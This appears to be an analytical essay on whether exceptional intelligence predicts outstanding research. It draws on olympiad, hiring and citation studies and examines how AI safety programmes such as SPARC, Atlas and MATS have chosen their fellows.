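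Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and about half as likely to earn one from a top department. They also published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if everyone had produced as much as contestants from rich countries, the group would have published 10% more and received 17% more citations.

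The researchers could not establish why olympiad contestants from poorer countries were less likely to become mathematicians. Universities there may be worse, people may need better-paid work, or contestants may have trained harder for the olympiad and cared less about mathematics for its own sake. The researchers did not find that contestants who did not become mathematicians had moved into other academic fields or visible posts in industry. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 64% of the gold medallists, so many able teenagers elsewhere presumably never compete.

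In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang extend the argument to other sciences and call teenage competitions a powerful signal of later scientific talent. The international science olympiads produce only about 1,000 medallists a year, so a funder could contact every one.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means at the top

Exceptional ability can greatly raise a person's chances of outstanding work even if most outstanding work comes from people whose ability is much less exceptional. Suppose that ability and achievement both follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.3 across the population, a figure used only for illustration because nobody has measured this correlation for science as a whole. People whose ability is *x* SDs above the mean will then average 0.3*x* SDs above the mean in achievement, with an SD of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954 around that average. Their chance of an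 achievement at least 3 SDs above the mean is therefore the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (3 − 0.3*x*) / 0.954.

| Ability | Equivalent IQ | Chance of an achievement 3 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 0.08% |
| +1 SD | 115 | 0.23% |
| +2 SD | 130 | 0.6% |
| +3 SD | 145 | 1.4% |

Someone with an IQ of 145, which is 3 SD above the mean, is about 17 times as likely as someone of average ability to be at least 3 SD above the mean in achievement. But in a population of a million, only about 1,350 people have an IQ of 145 or higher. About the same number are that far above the mean in achievement, and only about 24 people are in both groups. About 98% of top achievers therefore have IQs below 145, and roughly half have IQs below 115.

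A higher correlation changes the numbers considerably, but the conclusion still holds. At a correlation of 0.5, a person with an IQ of 145 has about a 4% chance of reaching the top, about 150 times the chance of an average person. About 94% of top performers still have an IQ below 145.

A funder with ten grants and no other information should give them to the people with the highest scores. But a field that admitted only people with such scores would lose nearly all of its best performers, unless the work required extreme ability. In that case, the correlation between scores and performance would be much higher than 0.3 among people who attempt the work. Many people who expect a few exceptional minds to solve alignment are in effect assuming that it requires extreme ability, and the cohort studies do not test that assumption.

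### Early stars and adult top performers

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real careers. Their review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, covers 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. They report that in several fields, the best young performers and the best adults are nearly 90% different people.

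Their measure of overlap divides the number of people in both groups by the number in either. If *p* is the share of early stars who later reach the top and *q* is the share of adult top performers who were early stars, then:

overlap = 1 / (1/*p* + 1/*q* − 1)

Among athletes, 18% of those who competed internationally as juniors did so again as adults, and 28% of adult internationals had done so as juniors. About 12% of all those who competed internationally at either age therefore did so at both. This measure of overlap can make early promise look less useful than it is. According to the review, for example, the top 1% of children by cognitive ability and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But the second group is five times the size of the first, so the two would be 80% different even if all of those children became top earners.

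The review's figures also show that junior internationals had 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching senior international championships. If 100 of 10,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors, about 18 of them will do so as adults, along with roughly 44 of the other 9,900. About 70% of the adult internationals therefore come from the larger group, even though each athlete in it is far less likely to reach that level.

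Güllich and colleagues go further and argue that, among the very best adults, weaker early performance is associated with a higher peak. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates began the years leading up to their award with less-cited work than 1,595 nominees who never won. German Nobel laureates were less likely than winners of the country's top national science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become professors. They had also worked or studied in more fields. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 62 points lower at age 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth, but that comparison includes only 24 players.

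The researchers offer three explanations. People who try several fields may find one that suits them better, they may learn how to learn, and they may avoid burning out or getting stuck in work they no longer enjoy. If the first two are right, a programme that trains teenagers in alignment alone could make them impressive at 20 but weaker researchers at 40.

Critics say the negative relation may result from how the sample was selected. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on a Danish blog, quotes Michel Nivard's reply that the pattern is "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations, as well as data from chess and athletics, in which selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage.

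Suppose, for example, that scientists enter the elite when their early performance and persistence add up to at least 10, and that their final achievement equals their persistence plus 0.3 times their early performance. One scientist gets in with 8 for early performance and 2 for persistence, and finishes with 4.4. Another gets in with 3 and 7, and finishes with 7.9. Within the elite, the scientist with the weaker start achieves more, even though a stronger start would have raised every scientist's final achievement.

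Güllich and colleagues had anticipated a related objection, and answered that restriction of range and regression to the mean could not explain why the relation turns negative. They are right about the simplest case, because a cut-off on adult performance alone would weaken a positive straight-line relation without reversing it. But people become Nobel nominees or professional chess players through a mixture of early and later success, and selecting on that mixture can make a positive relation negative, as it does in the example.

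They call top early performance "not a sensible selection criterion" and recommend looking for young people who are above average but not at the top. Their evidence supports considering late developers and people from other fields. But the comparison between laureates and nominees leaves out nearly everyone who started as either a good or an excellent 18-year-old mathematician, so it does not justify preferring the good one.

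### Ability tests in hiring

None of these studies measures achievement in alignment research, and alignment researchers disagree so much about which work is good that any such measure would be controversial. Research on hiring has the advantage of using supervisors' ratings of people in many kinds of jobs, including some that attract few exceptionally gifted applicants.

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.31. For years, psychologists had put it at about 0.51 and considered the tests among the best predictors of performance. Sackett and colleagues concluded that ability tests and other selection methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

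The dispute is about how to correct for range restriction, since researchers can rate the performance only of people who got the job. The usual correction to the correlation *r* among employees is:

corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²)

Here *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. Most studies test current employees and rarely record how much applicants' scores varied, so researchers borrowed values of *U* from studies in which employers had used the test to hire. Sackett and colleagues argue that those values were much too large for the other studies, because hiring by some other method barely narrows the range of test scores.

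Suppose an employer hires the top 30% of applicants and the correlation among employees is 0.25. The appropriate correction then depends on how the employer chose them:

| Basis for hiring | SD among employees as a share of applicants' SD | Approximate corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 51% | 0.45 |
| Something that correlates at 0.7 with the test | 80% | 0.31 |
| Something that correlates at 0.3 with the test | 97% | 0.26 |

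For employees chosen in the third way, the first correction would give a figure nearly twice the true one. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend no correction for studies of existing employees unless researchers have good evidence of how much the range had narrowed.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the reasoning behind that advice. If hiring methods often resemble the middle row more than the bottom one, leaving out the correction understates how well tests predict performance. Other critics object that the new estimate ignores job complexity. Earlier work found that ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs, so the correct figure for researchers could be above 0.31, though the dispute does not establish a particular number.

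The revision makes a modest difference to an employer choosing between two random applicants. At a correlation of 0.51, the applicant with the higher score would be the better worker about 67% of the time, compared with about 60% at 0.31. Both correlations are for applicants, and they are probably lower than the correlation in the general population because applicants' scores cover a narrower range.

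The recalculation also changed the ranking of the methods. Structured interviews may be the best predictor, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists. Their revised estimate is 0.42. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by rules set in advance. An AI safety organisation could easily adopt this method, and would probably learn more from it than from an informal impression of how clever someone seemed.

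## How unequal research output is, and what explains it

A small share of scientists produce a large share of papers and citations. Modest differences in several abilities can multiply into very unequal results, and so can early success and luck. The most productive scientists therefore need not be far more intelligent than the rest, but assuming that they are makes unequal output seem to support the belief that a few exceptional people will solve alignment.

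### How concentrated papers and citations are

The statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors falls roughly with the square of the number of papers they write:

authors with *n* papers ≈ (authors with one paper) / *n*²

For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. This is roughly an inverse-square law, though the exponent varies by discipline, according to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a blogger's review of this research. If the inverse-square law held exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, about 6% of authors would have ten or more, and they would account for 45% of all papers.

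Nintil also cites a count of the 15 million people who published scientific work between 1996 and 2011. Only 1% of them published every year, but they accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. These figures exaggerate the role of individuals, because most papers have several authors. The 15 million also include many people who published once as students and then left research.

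Among people who stay in science, output is much less unequal. In 2021 two effective altruists, Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, collected estimates for many kinds of work:

| What the estimate measures | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Value of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | Over 80% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among its more cited authors | 26% |
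| Career citations of scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Career papers of scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output of cooks and people in similar jobs | 3.7% |
| Output of mail carriers and people in similar jobs | 3.0% |

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. The top 1% of career scientists produce almost the same share of their group's papers as the top 1% of cooks do of their group's output, yet only the scientists' papers count as heavy-tailed. A reader who works in finance, commenting on *How much does performance differ between people*, wanted to ban the term because its mathematical meaning differs from its everyday one and people are bound to misunderstand each other.

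The top 10% of career scientists receive a third of all citations. Another common claim is that they get five times as many citations as the other 90%, an example given in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), in which 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice organisation, summarises the review. This is about right per person, but as a group the top 10% get half as many citations as everyone else.

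### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, the Nobel laureate whom Terman's test had missed as a boy, offered an explanation in 1957. He had counted publications and patents at Los Alamos, Brookhaven and other laboratories, and found that most researchers produced little while a few produced a great deal. He suggested that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. Think of a good problem.
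2. Work on it effectively.
3. Recognise a worthwhile result.
4. Decide when to stop and write it up.
5. Write adequately.
6. Learn from criticism.
7. Submit the paper to a journal.
8. Persist in making the changes the journal wants.

If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, and so on, then a person's output is proportional to the product of all eight:

output ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at each of eight steps will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much as the average person. When many independent factors multiply, output follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. Most people are then bunched at the low end, and a few are far above them.

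Very few people are 50% better at everything, but much smaller differences are enough to match the data on careers. If the eight abilities are independent and each has a standard deviation of about 20%, the top 1% of researchers will write about 4% of the papers, the same share as in the table.

*William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, written by an ecologist, calls the model comforting because a researcher can do well by being fairly good at all eight steps. Two of the steps are largely about coping with rejection, though academics tend to credit productive colleagues with good ideas and good writing. A serious weakness at one step can also cancel out great strengths at the others. Someone who is 50% better than average at seven steps, but submits papers only 5% as often as other people, will publish less than the average researcher. In 2009 Yudkowsky said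 he had mathematics that he had not written up for publication. In Shockley's model such work adds nothing to output, however good it is. A colleague who enjoys writing up results might help such a person more than another source of ideas would.

Intelligence can still be important in this model, because the same ability may help at several hurdles. If a more intelligent researcher were 20% better at five of them, output would be about 2.5 times as high. Shockley himself drew the elitist conclusion that laboratories should pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, who might produce ten times as much as the average but cost only 50% to 100% more. The case for offering Terence Tao millions of dollars is similar.

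### What else belongs in the product

Some effective altruists argue that their movement pays attention to too few of these factors. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compares intelligence to vitamin C, which is essential but can't replace other vitamins. The neglected traits it lists include wide reading, drive, independence of mind, kindness, and a willingness to criticise one's own ideas. Intelligent people are not noticeably less likely to favour evidence for their own side. Conscientiousness also predicts success in education, even among people with the same IQ.

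According to the essay, many of these traits are probably easier to improve than IQ. On a multiplicative model this is a strong reason to work on them, because a 10% improvement in any factor raises output by 10%. Kindness fits the model less well, since much of its benefit shows up in other people's work. A rude but brilliant researcher may have an excellent record and still reduce the group's total output.

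Several readers objected that a list of other useful traits does not show that effective altruists overrate intelligence. One guessed that intelligence and impact correlate at about 0.55 among highly engaged members, which would explain 30% of the variation in impact. This reader thought that members who were good with numbers would probably give similar figures, but that others would at first guess higher. The essay's author replied that the problem was more in people's behaviour than in their beliefs, and reported that relatively senior people had implied that certain organisations would be eager to hire anyone who was extremely smart. This is only one person's impression, but unlike the guessed correlation, it is about behaviour.

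In 2016 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller warned effective altruists that bright people can start competing over how bright they are instead of what they contribute. He expected more mathematics and more intricate arguments than a problem needed. If he was right, a community that rewards displays of intelligence will get more of them, perhaps at the expense of clearing the less glamorous hurdles.

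### Luck and the Q factor

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from whatever stays constant about a scientist. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published at least ten papers over at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Physicists often have their greatest success when young, but only because they publish most then. A typical physicist in this group writes 28 papers, so after the first five there is an 82% chance that the most cited is still to come. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same random timing in other creative fields.

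Hits were not spread evenly between people, however. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled the citations to a paper as a product of two factors:

citations = *Q* × *p*

The luck factor *p* changes from paper to paper, while *Q* stays the same throughout a scientist's career. According to Daniel and Todd, a physicist at the 99th percentile has a *Q* 2.9 times the median. A paper at the 99th percentile for luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as the same person's median paper. On these figures, luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in citations between single papers, on a logarithmic scale. A random paper by a median physicist will have more citations than a random paper by a physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* about 22% of the time.

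Over a whole career, luck mostly averages out, so a career total is roughly *Q* times the number of papers. Daniel and Todd conclude that these totals differ mainly because of *Q*, but the number of papers varies more than *Q* does, so it should matter at least as much.

Sinatra and colleagues interpret *Q* as individual ability, but any lasting advantage would raise it, such as a famous supervisor, a well-funded laboratory or a fashionable topic. They also left out everyone with a short career, so we can learn little from their results about how people who succeed in physics differ from those who give up.

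### Advantages that accumulate

Early success can bring resources and attention that make later success easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. Two equally able people can then end up with very different records because one was lucky early on.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, built a model of this kind in which talent plays no role. Earlier work had used misprints repeated across papers to estimate that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. In Simkin's model, authors are more likely to copy a reference if the scientist behind it already has many citations. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. If citations were distributed at random, the chance that at least one scientist would have three of the 25 most cited papers would be about 0.2%. With selective copying, this happened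 in more than half of the simulations.

So the citation pattern is not enough to show that *Q* is talent. Talent may still matter, and Simkin himself notes that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most cited 0.93% of mathematicians.

A further argument in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) is weaker. It rests on a correlation of only 0.19 between *Q* and winning a Nobel Prize, but correlations with very rare events are always low. If one scientist in 100 won the prize, even a normally distributed score that ranked every winner above everyone else would correlate with winning at only about 0.27.

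Studies of awards, several of which Nintil reviews, provide more direct evidence and suggest that fame alone adds few citations. When scientists became investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment, their papers from the year before gained about three citations on average, but older papers gained none. After scientists won a Nobel Prize, citations per paper fell by about 11% and later recovered.

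Money may have a larger effect. Young Dutch scientists who won an early grant received three times as much funding over the next eight years as those who did not, and were twice as likely to become full professors. The gap arose partly because unsuccessful applicants applied for less money afterwards. Nintil objects that the winners already had better records, so the grant itself may explain less than it seems to. Early funding could matter even more in alignment, where a first grant can decide whether a newcomer can work on the problem at all.

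### A few giants or many ordinary scientists

Unequal output does not show whether the most productive scientists depend on the others. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought they did, writing that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". Sociologists later called this the Ortega hypothesis, and named the opposite view after Newton, who wrote of standing on the shoulders of giants.

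Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by tracing the references in the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists. About 60% of the references were to work by people at nine leading departments, which employed 21% of physicists, and 70% were to work by people with at least one award, who made up 26% of physicists. Less important papers also relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Coles tentatively suggested that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down. Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, a column in *The Spectator*, asked more bluntly why countries should not curb the number of unproductive scientists.

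Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test with nearly 870,000 papers from 2003. In every broad field, the most cited papers drew more heavily on earlier highly cited work than ordinary papers did. The pattern held even for references to papers from the previous year, when nobody could have known how often those papers would later be cited. It was much weaker in the physical and social sciences than in medicine and biology. In the social sciences, this is possibly because researchers belong to many separate schools of thought, as alignment researchers do. However, the database covered very little of what social scientists cite.

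These studies show whom scientists credit, but not what would have happened without the scientists who get little credit. In the Coles' data, 30% of the references in leading papers went to physicists with no award. The Coles answered that such people were easy to replace, whereas someone like Murray Gell-Mann was not. That may be true of each of them individually, but somebody still has to do their work. Critics also pointed out that a paper may cite one well-known result and leave out ten lesser ones it depends on. Nintil thinks modern authors leave out little that matters.

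Stephen Cole later changed his mind. In *Little science, big science revisited*, Cole and Meyer (1985) studied the boom and bust in the hiring of American physicists between 1963 and 1975. If departments had hired weaker people during the boom, a smaller share of the new professors should have produced cited work. The share hardly changed, so the number of contributing physicists rose and fell with the number hired. But a single citation within three years is a low bar, and the study does not show that the number of outstanding physicists grew at the same rate.

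Small contributions can also help directly. *How Does Knowledge Come By?* (2017) cites research on Polymath, in which mathematicians work together online to solve a problem. A few people did most of the work, but the little that the others added was very useful.

*The problem of scientific greatness and the role of ordinary scientists* (2020) takes the case against giants further and argues that even the greatest scientists only make discoveries happen a little sooner. If Newton had died as a child, science today would probably look much the same. This is a good reason not to worship Newton. But a delay of 20 years, which hardly matters to the history of physics, could matter enormously for alignment if advanced AI arrives in the meantime.

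### How effective altruists used the evidence

Daniel and Todd wrote their review partly for people who recruit and hire for effective altruism. They reasoned that if recruiters could identify unusually effective people in advance, the movement should aim its outreach at a narrower group. They therefore distinguished how unequal people's results are from how unequal the best predictions of those results would be. Recruiters can use only the predictions, which are less unequal than the results because results also depend on luck.

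They found good evidence that predicted performance in science is heavy-tailed. Past citations predict future ones, and olympiad scores predict success in mathematics. But a reliable estimate of *Q* takes about 15 years of publications, which almost no newcomer to alignment has. Even a funder who knew every career physicist's *Q* and chose the top 1% would get papers with about three times the average number of citations. That is valuable, but far less than the hundredfold differences people sometimes imagine.

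Daniel and Todd still guessed that predicted performance is heavy-tailed in many complex jobs, and thought it was often reasonable to act on that assumption. They called the question debatable and their review shallow, and said the work had made them "a little less confident". The 80,000 Hours summary likewise says differences in performance are important but "often oversold".

Later forum posts that linked to the review include an announcement of the Future Forum conference, proposals for work on enhancing human minds, and a 2023 post about what justified the movement's elitism. These links show that the review became a standard reference in these debates, but they don't show that it changed hiring decisions.

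Readers of the review questioned whether citations and sales were the right measures. When most of the reward goes to the winner, a slightly better book or paper can get far more of both. One reader asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist who gets 1,000 times the citations, when the next best person's work might be nearly as good. For alignment, the answer depends on whether a slightly worse idea would make AI slightly less safe or would fail altogether.

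Another reader offered evidence that experts can sometimes pick winners. A Canadian programme rated inventions, and many inventors went ahead despite a bad rating, so researchers could check the ratings against what happened. Of the top-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of the lowest-rated. However, the assessors had a concrete invention to examine, so they had much more information than a recruiter gets from talking to a promising student.

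## How fellowships, funders and employers have selected people

Most applicants in AI safety are students or come from another field, so recruiters rarely have a research record to judge. Since 2012 a series of programmes have chosen among such applicants, and several have published their criteria and how many people they accepted. These records are better evidence than essays of whether admiration for intelligence decided who got in and who got money, though they seldom show how much each criterion counted.

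### A summer camp for olympiad contestants

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) first ran in 2012, the year Muehlhauser proposed his team of "superhero mathematicians". *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) lists Christiano, Salamon and three others as its founders. A former student writes in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, started the camp to interest mathematics students in alignment and effective altruism.

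At first, contest results counted for a great deal in selection for SPARC. The organisers filled much of the first camp by inviting teenagers they already had in mind. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch described the second as a camp for "high school students with top national rankings on mathematics competitions". Three of the five people he named as organisers or instructors had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

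Open Philanthropy (2016) gave the SPARC camp $304,000 over two years, when the camp's entire 2015 budget had been about $90,000. The funder's staff wrote that they couldn't assess SPARC's impact because the camp was too new and its students too young. They relied instead on their high opinion of several instructors, on contacts who knew the camp, and on the students' backgrounds, which made it "clear" to them that SPARC attracted unusually talented people. They hoped that some of the most mathematically gifted young Americans would take an interest in effective altruism and AI risk.

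Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2018 with $560,000, again citing students with "extremely high potential". Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) records another $700,000, and Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* (2024) describes a final "exit grant" of $180,000. The four grants total about $1.7 million.

SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, was less impressed by contest results than this suggests. In 2018 he told Davey that the camp took 30 to 35 students a year, most of whom had won olympiads in mathematics or computing. He thought the most useful thing for such students to learn next was usually not more mathematics. He taught classes on social skills and ran improvisation games. The camp had also tried admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, and Zhang said this had consistently gone well because they brought something the olympiad students lacked.

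By 2026 only three of about 30 students had been to the IMO, according to Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*. This may not be much of a change, since the earlier figure probably included national contests, which have many more winners. But the funding had changed, and quantitative trading firms, which also compete for young mathematicians, had put up $120,000 toward a yearly cost of $100,000 to $150,000.

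### Workshops and elite universities

MIRI recruited adults at a series of workshops called AIRCS. One recruiter who helped with them from 2018 to 2020 later described the workshops' clearest effect on any participant. That participant arrived with little interest in AI safety, decided by the end to work on it, and a few months later left another job to make AI more capable at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Recruiters who spend a few days with someone may judge that person's ability correctly and still have little idea how he or she will use it.

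University groups grew partly out of the camps. Critch reported in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising* that former students were forming and joining groups at MIT and Harvard concerned with effective altruism and humanity's future. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for work with promising young people. Its examples included SPARC and summer research programmes run by institutes at Stanford and Oxford. It also encouraged programmes that could reach up to tens of thousands of people a year, or people with few other ways into these circles.

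Harvard's admissions office has already screened students by test scores, so a student club that recruits there selects for measured ability even if its organisers never think about it. It also selects for family money and good schools. Yet Wentworth complained that the clubs had brought in too many ordinary science students, so elite recruitment evidently did not satisfy people who wanted a much higher standard.

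### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship, the most expensive search for young talent, began in April 2022. It offered about 100 teenagers a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer programme in California (*High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, 2022). Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund each provided $5 million (EA Forum, *Atlas Fellowship*).

The Atlas Fellowship's website, which now carries its *November 2023 Update* (2023), listed "intellectual ability" first among the four traits the fellowship looked for. The others were agency, an affinity for truth, and curiosity. Signs of intellectual ability included olympiad medals, original research, an ambitious personal project, or an SAT score of at least 1500. The organisers expected a promising applicant to have at least three of the four traits. They told people without medals or high scores to try the application's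 problems, since anyone who could solve them would do well.

In one of those problems, Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius do not, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone who has the gene analysing someone who doesn't? Yes, because if Carmen has it, she is analysing Darius, who doesn't, and if she lacks it, Brett is analysing her. The puzzle requires no mathematics, only the patience to consider both cases, so it is a fairer test than an olympiad medal for teenagers at schools where nobody has heard of olympiads. Applicants who passed the first stage answered longer written questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music, and then had one or more video interviews.

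Lumiere Education, a company that advises students, reports that Atlas chose 128 of over 7,000 applicants (1.8%) as fellows in 2022. Atlas counted 111 fellows from 18 countries at that summer's sessions.

A rejected applicant who had attended SPARC estimated in *Atlas Fellowship*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the programme cost $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. The applicant asked whether Atlas had found anyone SPARC would have missed, since many fellows seemed to come through olympiad communities. Friends in the programme had also said that many fellows' parents could already afford university. One reader replied that the fellows they had met were of "extremely high calibre", but admitted that this was a biased sample. The criticism is partly second-hand, but the question about overlap is a good one because a talent search adds little if it finds people other programmes have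 already found.

In 2023 Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000. Its organisers reported in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that fellows rated the programme 9 out of 10. The organisers thought it had been "fairly transformative" for about 30% of fellows, but had no figures for similar teenagers who narrowly missed a place. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022 and another $2 million later, bringing its total to $8.8 million, about five times what it gave SPARC over eight years. Atlas closed in November 2023. Its co-founder wrote that funders were unlikely to support the expansion he had wanted, that the programme had succeeded less than he had hoped, and that he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety directly.

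### MATS and the research fellowships

Fellowships for adults can test more relevant skills. The best known is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs newcomers with research mentors. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders* and the comments below it, reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS also became more selective about mentors, accepting all of them in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

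Other programmes are just as selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on recruitment, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026. If the average acceptance rate were 3%, that would mean 67,000 to 83,000 applications.

Those figures are for applications, though, and many people send several. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places, and nobody takes more than one place. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 30% of the people get in somewhere.

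A low rate also reveals nothing about the quality for which a programme selects. A lottery with one winner in a hundred is extremely selective. If a programme's ratings of applicants have a correlation *r* with IQ, the people it accepts will on average exceed the typical applicant by:

gain in IQ = *r* × *i* × *s*

Here *i* is the average rating of the people accepted, in SDs above the average applicant, and *s* is the SD of applicants' IQs. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and an SD of 12 points. Nobody has published the real values.

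| Share accepted | Average rating of those accepted | Average IQ above the typical applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.10 SD | 4 points |
| 4.3% | 2.12 SD | 8 points |
| 3% | 2.27 SD | 8 points |
| 1.8% | 2.46 SD | 9 points |

On these assumptions, the fall in MATS's acceptance rate would have raised its fellows' average IQ by about 4 points. If the typical applicant's IQ fell by 4 points between 2022 and 2025, that would cancel the rise. Applications grew about twentyfold over roughly the same period, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so the kind of person who applies has probably changed a good deal.

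Selection is also noisy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance, and that staff who receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Similar programmes may look for different things, so an excellent candidate for one may be rejected by another. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that their staff would rather leave a place empty than take someone they doubt.

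### Whether the fellows got better

Kidd, who helps run MATS, says that its standard has risen with every cohort. As evidence he cites mentors' ratings, the jobs fellows later get, and scores on CodeSignal, a standardised programming test. One commenter, who has long judged grant applications, was astonished and thought it "very very obvious" that the median fellow had become worse and that half of the fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival.

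Much of this disagreement is about what "better" means. Kidd agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and considered this good. He said MATS mainly finds and trains "Iterators", its name for people who are good at running and refining experiments. A smaller share of each cohort are strong "Connectors", who link theory to experiment and open new lines of research, though he thought their total number had grown. The commenter placed little value on extra machine learning skill, and suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because MATS had recruited mentors who wanted that skill. Ratings by the same mentors over several years would help to test this suspicion.

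Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They recalled that the fourth had several people who stood out, but also more "very incompetent people". This is one person's memory, but it fits what one would expect from a stricter test of ordinary skills, which removes weak candidates and may also reject unusual ones. Such a test helps a field that needs many sound researchers, but if progress depends on a few exceptional people, losing even one of them could outweigh the benefit of removing weak candidates.

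Neither side in this argument proposed choosing fellows by general intelligence. The former fellow thought selectors already relied on academic record, coding and machine learning experience, and wanted them to assess originality too.

### What career advisers say about ability

Advice on how clever an alignment researcher must be has varied widely. In 2022 an effective altruist organiser urged most of the movement's early-career members to try technical alignment research for a few months. The organiser made an exception for anyone who had studied reasonably hard for the mathematics section of the SAT and still scored below 700, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. Well over 100,000 Americans reach that score each year, so this standard was far lower than MIRI's old olympiad standard.

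The organiser knew that some researchers thought the field needed a handful of "super-geniuses" like von Neumann, and that "mere geniuses" would only get in the way. But the organiser thought there was a good chance they were wrong, because organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic had found uses for people who were merely very good. In May 2023 the organiser withdrew the recommendation, because alignment research had come to look harder and policy work more promising. The organiser now advised only people with "outlier" research talent to choose research over policy. The recommended standard had risen within about a year, without any new evidence about how research success depends on ability.

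Another contributor to the same post suggested a less demanding test, which measures interest more than talent. Newcomers should first spend at least six hours trying to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If those were among the worst hours of their week, the contributor suggested, alignment research might be the wrong career for them.

A career adviser gave similar advice to someone who asked how people who were "smart" but not the next von Neumann should think about their intelligence. The adviser replied that some people obsess over intelligence and badly undervalue conscientiousness, which leads to "silly social competitions around who is smarter". He or she suggested reading some papers, trying to replicate a few, and then applying for jobs and training programmes. If none of this worked, the person could try a doctorate, a job in industry, or another role in the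 field. People who follow this advice learn from their results whether they are suited to the work, instead of guessing from an old test score.

### What employers want and cannot find

Employers mostly report a shortage of experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* summarises interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers at safety organisations. He found that they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they chose people who could already work independently. Such an organisation will turn away a brilliant graduate because nobody has time to train one. Research managers are especially scarce and, according to the review, a good one need not be a great researcher.

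The review also finds shortages of information security experts, people who understand both technology and policy, and senior operations staff. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Many of them had little professional experience when they started, and even veterans of the field disagree about which work is good.

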